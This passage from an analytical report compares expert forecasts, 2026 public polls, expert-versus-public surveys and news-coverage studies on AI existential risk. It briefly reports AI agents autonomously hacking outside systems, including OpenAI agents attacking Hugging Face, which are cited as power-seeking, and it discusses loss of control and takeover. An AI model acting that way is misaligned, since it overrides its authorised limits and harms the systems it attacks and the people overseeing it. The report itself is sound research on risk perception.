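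### Forecasts for the next thousand years

The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These harms were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median total probability was 30 per cent among sceptics and 40 per cent among concerned participants.

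The sceptics spread their probability over the whole period, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. But both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such AI would acquire power over the physical world and how society would respond.

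The time limit and the list of harms changed together, so we can't tell from these answers how much of the convergence came from each. We also can't check a thousand-year forecast. But "sceptic" is a misleading label for people who see a nearly one-in-three chance that AI will eventually do humanity severe harm.

### Which questions have answers by late 2026

Nearly all the highly ranked questions have deadlines in 2030 or later. They can be answered "yes" before the deadline, but "no" only once it has passed.

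The question most clearly answered "yes", whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, ranked low. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 10 per cent. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026, among the most striking advances in AI since 2023, almost certainly settle it. Yet the median sceptic had said that a "yes" would make no real difference to their forecast, and the concerned group expected it to make them slightly less worried.

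The question about developers disabling a power-seeking system is harder to judge. In the conditional trees version, autonomous hacking counts as power-seeking, and OpenAI's agents did that when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system, and it is unclear whether ending a test counts.

METR's own work doesn't suggest that the answer on the three abilities is "yes". Its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

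The five safety researchers show no sign yet of becoming calmer. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, gave public warnings in 2026, though a person can halve a high estimate and still be alarmed.

All these rankings assume that people can predict how an answer would change their forecasts, and there is some reason to doubt that. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters in the conditional trees study roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and the other from 1 to 4.2 per cent, although the deadlines of the questions they had scored were still years away. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the news in those months, or thinking through the scenarios, may have caused the change.

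## What the public answers, and how it compares with experts

In September 2026, the warnings of AI insiders became major news in the United States. According to *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, President Donald Trump called the extinction risk a hoax on 14 September, and around the same time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed the call for a slowdown. Pollsters began asking Americans about the issue almost immediately, so their results reflect opinion at a time when it was getting unusual attention. In one poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down.

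### Five polls in sixteen days

Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a "significant" risk and 26 per cent a "moderate" one. The total is 63 per cent, which the newspaper rounds up to about two-thirds, but it falls to 37 per cent without the "moderate" answers. Landymore (2026) reported the result under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although Public First had asked how large the risk was, not how frightened people felt.

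Other pollsters asked different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern about human survival. It surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll about the companies' precautions. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

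| Pollster | Dates (September 2026) | US adults | Margin of error | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 | 2,064 | ±2.2 points | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 | 1,277 | ±3 points | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
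| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | ±3.5 points | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 | ±2.9 points | Pace of AI development in the US | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Seventy-three per cent of Americans have some concern about human survival, and the same percentage, by coincidence, think AI companies have been too careless about "serious harm", which could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

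AP-NORC also asked what the government should treat as important. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This is the only question in the table's four polls that mentions human control, but it asks about a priority, and people can consider control important without expecting it to be lost.

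For the fifth poll, YouGov questioned 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do harm. When Quinnipiac asked its respondents which of the two concerned them more, 52 per cent chose human misuse and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. This order matches that of the AI researchers surveyed by University College London (UCL), who mentioned malicious use and misuse far more often than control.

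Most of Trump's voters did not share his dismissal of the danger. In the Politico poll, 60 per cent of them saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters. The parties were further apart on the speed of development in the AP-NORC poll, where 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was too fast.

### The same question in six countries

Public First asked its question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same days, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says that between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk. Between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or non-existent. Across the six countries, including the United States, an average of 12 per cent chose the strongest answer,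 that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so the American figure of 17 per cent is unusually high.

France was closer to the average. Clubic reports that 12.2 per cent of the French sample thought destruction almost certain, 23.5 per cent saw a significant risk and 26.6 per cent a moderate one. Only 6.3 per cent ruled out any danger.

About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, and 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. French respondents gave almost identical answers about laboratory staff, at 49.2 and 25.4 per cent. It is therefore hard to contrast an alarmed public with calm experts, because many people had just heard the warnings from those they took to be experts and believed them.

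Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, read the poll differently. He told Politico, in remarks repeated by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, that it reflected a classic technology panic, in which people have heard frightening stories about AI but have not yet felt its benefits. In every country polled except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. If Chilson is right, fear should fall as people gain experience. The AP-NORC poll casts some doubt on this, because adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over, even though younger adults generally use AI more. But age groups differ in many ways, so a better test would follow the same people as they start to use AI.

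The choice of answers in a poll can also greatly affect support for a policy. Public First offered Americans two options, and 48 per cent preferred to pause development because AI is already "good enough", while 31 per cent preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many of the people who chose a pause in the first poll would probably have settled for a slowdown if Public First had offered one, so the 48 per cent may overstate support for a halt.

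### Why "concerned", "moderate risk" and "5 per cent" have no common scale

The public's 63 or 73 per cent and the median of 5 per cent from the AI Impacts survey do not show that the public is more than ten times as worried as researchers, because the public figures are shares of people and the researchers' figure is a probability. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, whose comparison of German citizens and AI experts is discussed below, confuse the two when they write that a third of the experts in Müller and Bostrom's poll considered superintelligence a bad development. Those experts had given a bad outcome an average probability of about a third.

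Public First did not define "moderate" in its poll, so how the public compares with researchers depends on what probability people had in mind. If they meant 5 per cent or more, the two groups hardly differ. In the poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 58 per cent of researchers gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, assuming that human-level AI arrives. If "moderate" starts at 10 per cent, the researchers' share is between 41 and 51 per cent, depending on which extinction question one uses. If it starts at 30 per cent, researchers look much less worried than the public.

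People also choose such words partly based on how bad the outcome would be. A 10 per cent chance of rain is a low risk, but Didier Coeurnelle of the campaign group PauseAI told Politico that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding. One person might call a 5 per cent chance of extinction "significant" because extinction is terrible, while another might call it "very low" because 5 is a small number.

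"Concerned" is vaguer still, because it describes a feeling. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how concerned they were about AI in general, and 38 per cent were very concerned and 42 per cent somewhat concerned. In September, when the question was about a threat to human survival, 38 per cent were again very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. One would expect far fewer people to worry about extinction than about AI in general, which also covers risks such as job losses and fraud. Many respondents probably used both questions to express the same general unease, though the events of the summer may have raised concern about survival to the level of concern about AI in general.

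In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, 54 per cent said AI would threaten humanity and 31 per cent said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Much of the rise from 54 to 73 per cent could come from the wording rather than from growing alarm. The earlier figure counts people who said AI *will* threaten humanity, while the later one counts anyone at least somewhat concerned that it *could potentially* do so, a concern people can have even if they expect AI to help.

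The polls also set no deadline. Respondents judged whether AI would eventually destroy humanity, or whether "future AI systems" might threaten it, whereas expert forecasts usually stop at 2100 or after 100 years. Someone who thinks the danger is 300 years away could truthfully tell Public First that the risk is significant and give a forecasting tournament a probability close to zero.

### How firmly people hold these beliefs

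Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all those polled, 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

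Subtracting that quarter from the 27 per cent leaves about 2 per cent of voters who thought extinction likely and gave AI high priority, or roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction. Among voters who didn't expect it, 5 to 6 per cent gave AI high priority. Expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people thought AI an important political issue.

Some of these voters may expect extinction in the distant future, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Still, the simplest explanation is that many who ticked "likely" were expressing distrust of AI rather than a belief they would act on. The same may be true of researchers, who seldom name extinction as their main worry.

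The poll took place three months before the September warnings, and concern may have become more serious since. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society reached 39 per cent in September, up from 36 in August and the highest since the series began in March, though the three-point rise is about the size of the margin of error. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also found growing worry in Britain after the warnings.

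### From 5 per cent to one in 15 million

The probability the public gives depends heavily on how the question is asked. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also surveyed the public. When they asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked people to complete the phrase "a 1 in X chance", and showed them the odds of some rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million.

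Five per cent is 1 in 20, so the second answer is lower by a factor of

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{20} = 750{,}000$$

The first answer implies an expected 400 million deaths, and the second implies about 530 deaths. A government would make preventing extinction its main task if it took the first number literally, but would give priority to road safety if it relied on the second.

Both medians are for human extinction from any cause. The 5 per cent is therefore not the public's estimate of the danger from AI, and it matches the AI Impacts median only by coincidence.

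The organisers changed both the form of the answer and the examples. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One pointed out that people see percentages used for events such as elections, where most chances lie between 5 and 95 per cent, and odds of one in a million used for lotteries. On that view, the form alone would raise or lower answers. Another thought the examples mattered more and suggested swapping them, so that people answering in percentages would see rare events, such as death by lightning, and people answering in odds would see common ones, such as a die landing on five. If the examples were responsible, estimates given in percentages should then fall and those given in odds should rise.

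Neither format is neutral. A blank box for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers, while a list of very rare events suggests that the organisers think extinction belongs among them. The experiment shows that most members of the public have no stable estimate of the probability of extinction for a survey to measure.

### Whether experts are prone to the same effect

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought that the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public. Most of the experts already had considered views on these risks, and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. Their forecasts support this. Both groups answered in percentages and still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 far below 1 per cent, so the format evidently didn't stop them from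 giving very small numbers.

That defence is weaker for the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Few of them had thought a great deal about the subject, and their answers changed with the wording of the question.

Another commenter replied to the employee that experts could be much less susceptible than the public and still be badly affected. If odds and examples moved researchers by half as many powers of ten as they moved the public, the factor would be the square root of 750,000, or about 870, and the researchers' median would fall from 5 per cent to about 1 in 17,000. An effect this large is only a possibility, but it makes the 5 per cent less reliable than the size of the AI Impacts sample suggests.

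The comparison between the public and researchers is in one respect more reliable than either figure alone. If both groups answer in percentages and the format inflates their answers to a similar degree, the format cannot explain why one group's answers are higher. If it inflates the public's answers more, as the employee suspected, it causes part of any gap between the two groups.

### What people name without a prompt

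An open question avoids suggesting a number or a danger to respondents. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) of the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The researchers used an AI model to sort the answers into categories, checked its work by hand, and weighted the results to match the British population.

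Climate change came first, named by 58 per cent of people, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 per cent), pandemics (37 per cent) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25 per cent). Only 9 per cent named AI or robots, slightly fewer than those who named natural disasters. Similar studies by the Existential Risk Observatory found figures of about 7 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the Netherlands.

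In 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list, and 17 per cent picked AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. But 38 per cent picked climate change, a smaller share than later named it unprompted. Elsey and Moss think people may not consider extinction from AI until somebody mentions it, or may consider it but fear looking silly if they write it down.

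These surveys date from before the events of 2026, and an open question today would surely produce more mentions of AI. The results for a single danger nevertheless cover a remarkable range:

| Survey | What people did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | Named three likely causes of extinction | 9% named AI |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Picked up to three causes from a list | 17% picked AI |
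| Jain, US, June 2026 | Said whether extinction from AI was likely | 27% said likely |
| Public First, US, September 2026 | Rated the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | Rated their concern about human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, US, before 2024 | Gave a probability of extinction from AI before 2100 | Median 15% |

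Time and country explain some of the differences, but the figures rise mainly as the questions require less from respondents. In the first survey people have to think of AI themselves, while in the fifth they only have to say they have some concern. Someone could therefore cite the first row to show that the public ignores the danger, or the fifth to show that it is panicking.

Only the last row gives a probability, so only it can be compared with the researchers' 5 per cent. Its median, 15 per cent, is three times as high. Yet the most common answer in that American survey was about 1 per cent, so many people thought extinction very unlikely while others gave high figures. The 15 per cent is for AI alone, but it is also three times what the tournament's public sample gave for extinction from all causes combined, which is another reason to put little weight on these numbers.

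### Experts expect more benefit

Asking the public and experts the same questions allows a fairer comparison. Several studies have done this, and their results differ depending on whether the questions were about benefits, speed or catastrophe.

The public and experts differ most on AI's benefits. In 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, most of whom it found through conferences. Its report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 51 per cent felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of experts. Sixty-four per cent of the public and 39 per cent of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

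Another survey supports the finding on the public. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March about the next ten years, and also found that 17 per cent expected a positive effect and 42 per cent a negative one. The public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel were much more hopeful (42 per cent expected a positive effect), probably because they are unusually keen on forecasting.

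The public's pessimism also varies, and many people seem to view AI in science more favourably than AI in their daily lives. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked Americans about the use of AI in science and technology, and 45.4 per cent agreed that it would make life better for the average person, while 34.9 per cent agreed that it would make life worse. When Quinnipiac asked people about their own day-to-day lives, 53 per cent expected more harm than good. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5 per cent expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 per cent expected valuable ones, so some respondents expected both.

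### Who expects faster progress

The public has sometimes expected AI to advance faster than experts have. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI researchers and non-experts when there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2061 among the experts and 2039 among the non-experts. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

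Anthropic found the opposite when it polled its own staff and US adults in August 2026 (*The AI expectations gap*, October 2026). Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The two groups differed mainly about the future and largely agreed about what AI could already do.

The two polls are more than nine years apart, concern different milestones, and surveyed very different experts. Walsh's experts were mostly academics, who at the time had good reasons to think that machines were far from human ability. Anthropic's staff chose to work at a company that builds the most advanced models, can see unreleased systems, and gain financially if progress is fast. Academics surveyed in 2026 might well give answers between those of the staff and the public.

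The German comparison suggests that the kind of ability matters as well. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, showed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. Experts were much more confident than the public that AI would carry out medical diagnoses and help people with their tasks. The public was more inclined to think that AI would be more intelligent than humans or have its own consciousness.

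### Extinction and loss of control in the German study

Each person rated a random 15 of the study's 71 statements. For each statement, respondents used six-point scales to say whether it would happen, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would consider it positive or negative. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, where zero is the midpoint and one step on the original scale is worth 40 points. The scores are not probabilities, so −20 does not mean a 40 per cent chance.

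| In ten years, AI... | Will it happen? Experts | Will it happen? Public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −5.9 | +17.6 | 15.7 | 49.0 |
| can optimise itself | +58.0 | +45.0 | 30.4 | 43.0 |
| is misused by criminals | +90.5 | +67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
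| independently writes news | +81.0 | +55.5 | 70.2 | 50.3 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +66.7 | +13.0 | 62.3 | 38.2 |

The first two rows are the best direct evidence that experts think a disaster less likely than the public does. On average, experts firmly rejected the idea that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, while the public only leaned against it. The public leaned towards expecting a loss of control, while experts leaned against expecting one.

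The experts also distinguished much more sharply than the public between loss of control and the destruction of humanity. They scored loss of control over 50 points higher, only about half a step below the middle of the scale. Their −76 was for the destruction of humanity, so it doesn't show that they dismiss the idea of uncontrollable AI. They thought it more likely than the public did that AI would be able to optimise itself, which is a first requirement for an intelligence explosion, but they were less worried about it.

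The ten-year limit also affects the comparison with experts. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 150 times the chance by 2030. An expert who was sure that AI would not destroy humanity within ten years could still see a substantial chance of it happening by the end of the century.

Some of the gap may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Respondents also rated how positive or negative each development would be, and the public gave the destruction of humanity an average of −43.4, compared with −80.8 from experts. (The paper's text describes the public as more negative about this statement, but its table shows the opposite.) Few people can think the end of humanity is only moderately bad, so many public respondents must have avoided the ends of the scale, answered carelessly or refused to take the statement seriously. All three habits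 pull an average towards the middle, so a public that agreed with the experts about extinction would still have scored well above −76. But this can't explain the result on loss of control, because these habits pull an average towards zero, and the public's average was on the opposite side of zero from the experts'.

The expert sample is the study's main weakness. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers, starting with their own academic networks, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 in the final sample, 77 lived in Germany and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. Because each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, only about 25 experts rated each one. With so few people and such varied answers, a gap of less than about 25 points on a single statement could easily be due to chance. The gaps on extinction (56 points) and loss of control (42) are larger.

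### Where experts are the more alarmed

In the last three rows of the table, experts were more worried than the public. They thought it more likely that criminals would misuse AI, that AI would write news by itself and that it would favour some groups of people over others, and they rated all three as riskier. The difference on favouritism is the most striking, at 54 points for likelihood. Experts also gave higher risk ratings to AI that watches people in public, divides society or falls under the influence of an elite. Several of these differences could each be due to chance, but they form a consistent pattern, and they concern problems researchers have already seen in working systems.

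Experts rated their personal risk from the destruction of humanity, which they could hardly survive, at 30.7, far below the 77.8 they gave criminal misuse. They must have combined how bad each event would be with how likely they thought it was. The public's ratings show the same pattern, so the risk columns do not measure how serious people think each outcome would be.

In Brauner and colleagues' model of people's overall opinion of AI, perceived benefits counted about three times as much as perceived risks among experts, and about twice as much among the public. People who agree about the risks could therefore still disagree about whether AI is good for the world. This may be why experts can worry more than the public about bias and crime and still view AI more favourably, as they also did in the UCL survey.

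Pew found that experts and the public disagreed less about particular harms than about AI as a whole. For example, 70 per cent of the experts and 66 per cent of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

One group of experts gives higher figures for extinction than the public does. The safety specialists at the February 2026 summit gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, compared with 15 per cent for extinction from AI in Rethink Priorities' American survey. The specialists were asked a broader question, and such a meeting attracts people who are already worried. A newspaper that interviewed only these specialists would still find experts more alarmed than its readers, but it would find the academics in the German study much calmer.

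## What the news reports and whether it causes fear

If news coverage is what makes people afraid of an AI takeover, outlets must write about it fairly often, and the stories must make people who see them more worried. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with data from 2024 or earlier.

### How often news stories mention existential risk

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos examined English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched a news database for 41 keywords related to AI, kept only national news outlets, and downloaded 42,853 articles. Most of the articles they could not download were missing or behind a paywall. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm from AI and summarise the harms in each.

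Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article could fall into several categories.

| Category | Share of articles reporting harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election manipulation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance, harm to mental health |
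| Content safety | 8.3% | Abusive or violent material |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

About 1,180 articles, under 3 per cent of everything the team downloaded, mentioned an existential risk. The share of articles that reported harm was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent, and was somewhat higher in right-wing outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-wing ones (6.8 per cent).

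AI researchers mention the subject about as often. In the 2024 University College London (UCL) survey, between 4.0 and 7.4 per cent of researchers' answers were about existential risk or alignment and control, both of which the news category covers. The comparison is rough, because the average article mentioned about three harms, while UCL asked each researcher for only one worry. Still, it gives no sign that the news of those years covered extinction much more often than researchers raised it.

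The 7.2 per cent figure is probably imprecise. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders, so Allaham and colleagues dropped six of their twelve categories and kept those in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the harms. Existential risk came fifth among the six that remained, and its rank among all twelve is unknown. If the model missed 30 per cent of the articles on existential risk and wrongly added none, the true share would be about 10 per cent. The method also counts a passing mention the same as a front-page story.

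Similar coverage can look more alarming when it is sorted into different categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos analysed 12,385 articles on AI harms from the same period, published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time they used the seven broad categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository, the catalogue behind the Delphi study of 272 experts. None of the seven covers only existential risk. The closest, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles and 21.4 per cent of the Israeli ones.

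The category includes ordinary faults as well as machines out of control, so that figure does not prove that a fifth of reporting on AI harms concerns machines out of control. In the United States, left-wing outlets' articles in this category were mostly about systems that did not work well, such as chatbots with safeguards that users could easily break. Right-wing outlets concentrated on dangerous abilities that might cause mass harm or extinction. American articles dealt more often with social, economic and environmental harm (37.3 per cent) and malicious use (31.1 per cent).

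### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, looked for a change in tone around the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. In the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, software labelled the "semantic frames", which are the types of situation that words call to mind. For example, the verb "warn" calls to mind a situation with a speaker, a message and a topic.

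After the launch, the share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose only from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, but the number of articles in the sample rose from 132 a month to 842. The number with a danger frame therefore rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377. People who remember a surge of worrying stories in early 2023 are probably right, even though the typical article changed much less.

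A word like "risk" can also appear in a story about AI detecting cancer, so two people read 400 of the sentences with danger frames, half from each period. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other found 31 and 67.5 per cent. (These are shares of sentences that already contained a danger frame, not of all AI news.)

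Much of the increase came from specific misuses, such as fraud and abuse. But the share of the sentences that described vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Ryazanov and colleagues describe the coverage as more alarmist. It could also have become more accurate, since a new tool had made it easier to cheat in exams and write convincing scam emails. Counting frames cannot show whether a warning was justified. Their sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement.

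### Enthusiastic and dismissive coverage

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* finds little support in the research for the complaint, made by many computer scientists, that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. In a 2018 study of British news by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which Nielsen directed, nearly 60 per cent of articles on AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies from various countries found mostly positive coverage that treated AI as an economic subject.

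Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI, so it describes press coverage of a less capable technology. It covers roughly the years in which AI100, Stanford's long-running study of AI, contrasted its calm findings with "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. The press did publish such predictions, but they were not typical. People who work on AI may remember the articles illustrated with a Terminator better than the many routine ones about product launches.

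Some coverage has dismissed fears about AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people judge risks in public debate, describes a 2023 editorial in which the journal Nature told readers to stop talking about an "AI doomsday". A week later, the Washington Post published a piece that similarly dismissed existential risk.

Other studies found mixed coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises an analysis of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. All three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as unavoidable but its effects as uncertain. João Magalhães, one of the two researchers, thinks this sense of inevitability served the interests of large technology companies. This criticism is different from an accusation of scaremongering,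 though the same article could both make AI seem inevitable and scaremonger about it.

Bar-Ilan University, describing another study of news about ChatGPT, calls the journalists "apocalyptic" when they wrote about politics. One of its examples is the American broadcaster NPR explaining, correctly, that the chatbot can confidently make things up. Studies that measure "alarm" may be counting warnings as mild as this one.

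All of these samples end by October 2024. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies' systems and company staff have publicly predicted disaster, so existential risk very probably takes up a larger share of the news in 2026. The 7.2 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable description of current coverage.

### What Dutch readers learned from the news

The public and the press may both be worried because they are reacting to the same events, so their shared worry does not show that one influenced the other. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by following the same people over time. The "moral panic" in the title is a period of intense and mostly negative public debate in which a threat appears larger than it is. The researchers surveyed Dutch adults in four rounds between January and October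 2023, starting with 1,212 usable respondents and ending with 750, and collected 2,056 articles on ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites.

They then estimated how much of this coverage each person had seen:

$$\text{exposure} = \ln \sum_i u_i a_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the number of days a week the person reads outlet $i$, and $a_i$ is the number of articles on ChatGPT the outlet published in the four weeks before the survey. For someone who reads a newspaper with 20 such articles five days a week and a website with 10 such articles two days a week, the sum is 120 and the score is about 4.8. To measure exposure to negative or positive coverage, the team also considered the tone of each outlet's articles.

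People who saw more coverage learned about ChatGPT sooner. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the statistical model predicts that 54 per cent of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would have heard of it by the next round, compared with 45 per cent of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below).

The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on opinions. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure to negative news was associated with a change of −0.01 standard deviations (standard error 0.04) in how good people thought ChatGPT would be for society. The plausible range is −0.09 to +0.07, and even an effect at the low end would be small. There was also no sign of panic. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average opinion was 3.58 in the first of these rounds and 3.59 in the last, and the share of negative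 sentences in the news fell during the year.

This is decent evidence that ordinary reporting on a chatbot did not frighten Dutch readers. It is much weaker evidence about stories of extinction, because the survey asked only about ChatGPT's effect on society. Dubèl and colleagues also did not know which articles people had read, and errors in measuring exposure tend to make a real effect look smaller. They note that they could not test whether the media would drive a panic, because no panic took place.

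### Experiments with frightening headlines

An experiment can show cause and effect more directly, because participants are assigned stories at random. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

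The headlines on existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 0.28 points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if a quarter of the readers moved up one step and nobody else changed. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

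So the news can cause some fear of existential risk, but five alarming headlines in a row had only a small effect. The experiments do not show whether the effect lasts a week, or how much it would grow if people read such headlines every day for a year. Many participants had presumably seen similar stories before, which would make the measured effect smaller than that of hearing the idea for the first time.

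Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics often say. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Whatever they read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. These results answer the criticism as far as public concern goes, but talk of extinction could still distract politicians, who have limited time and money.

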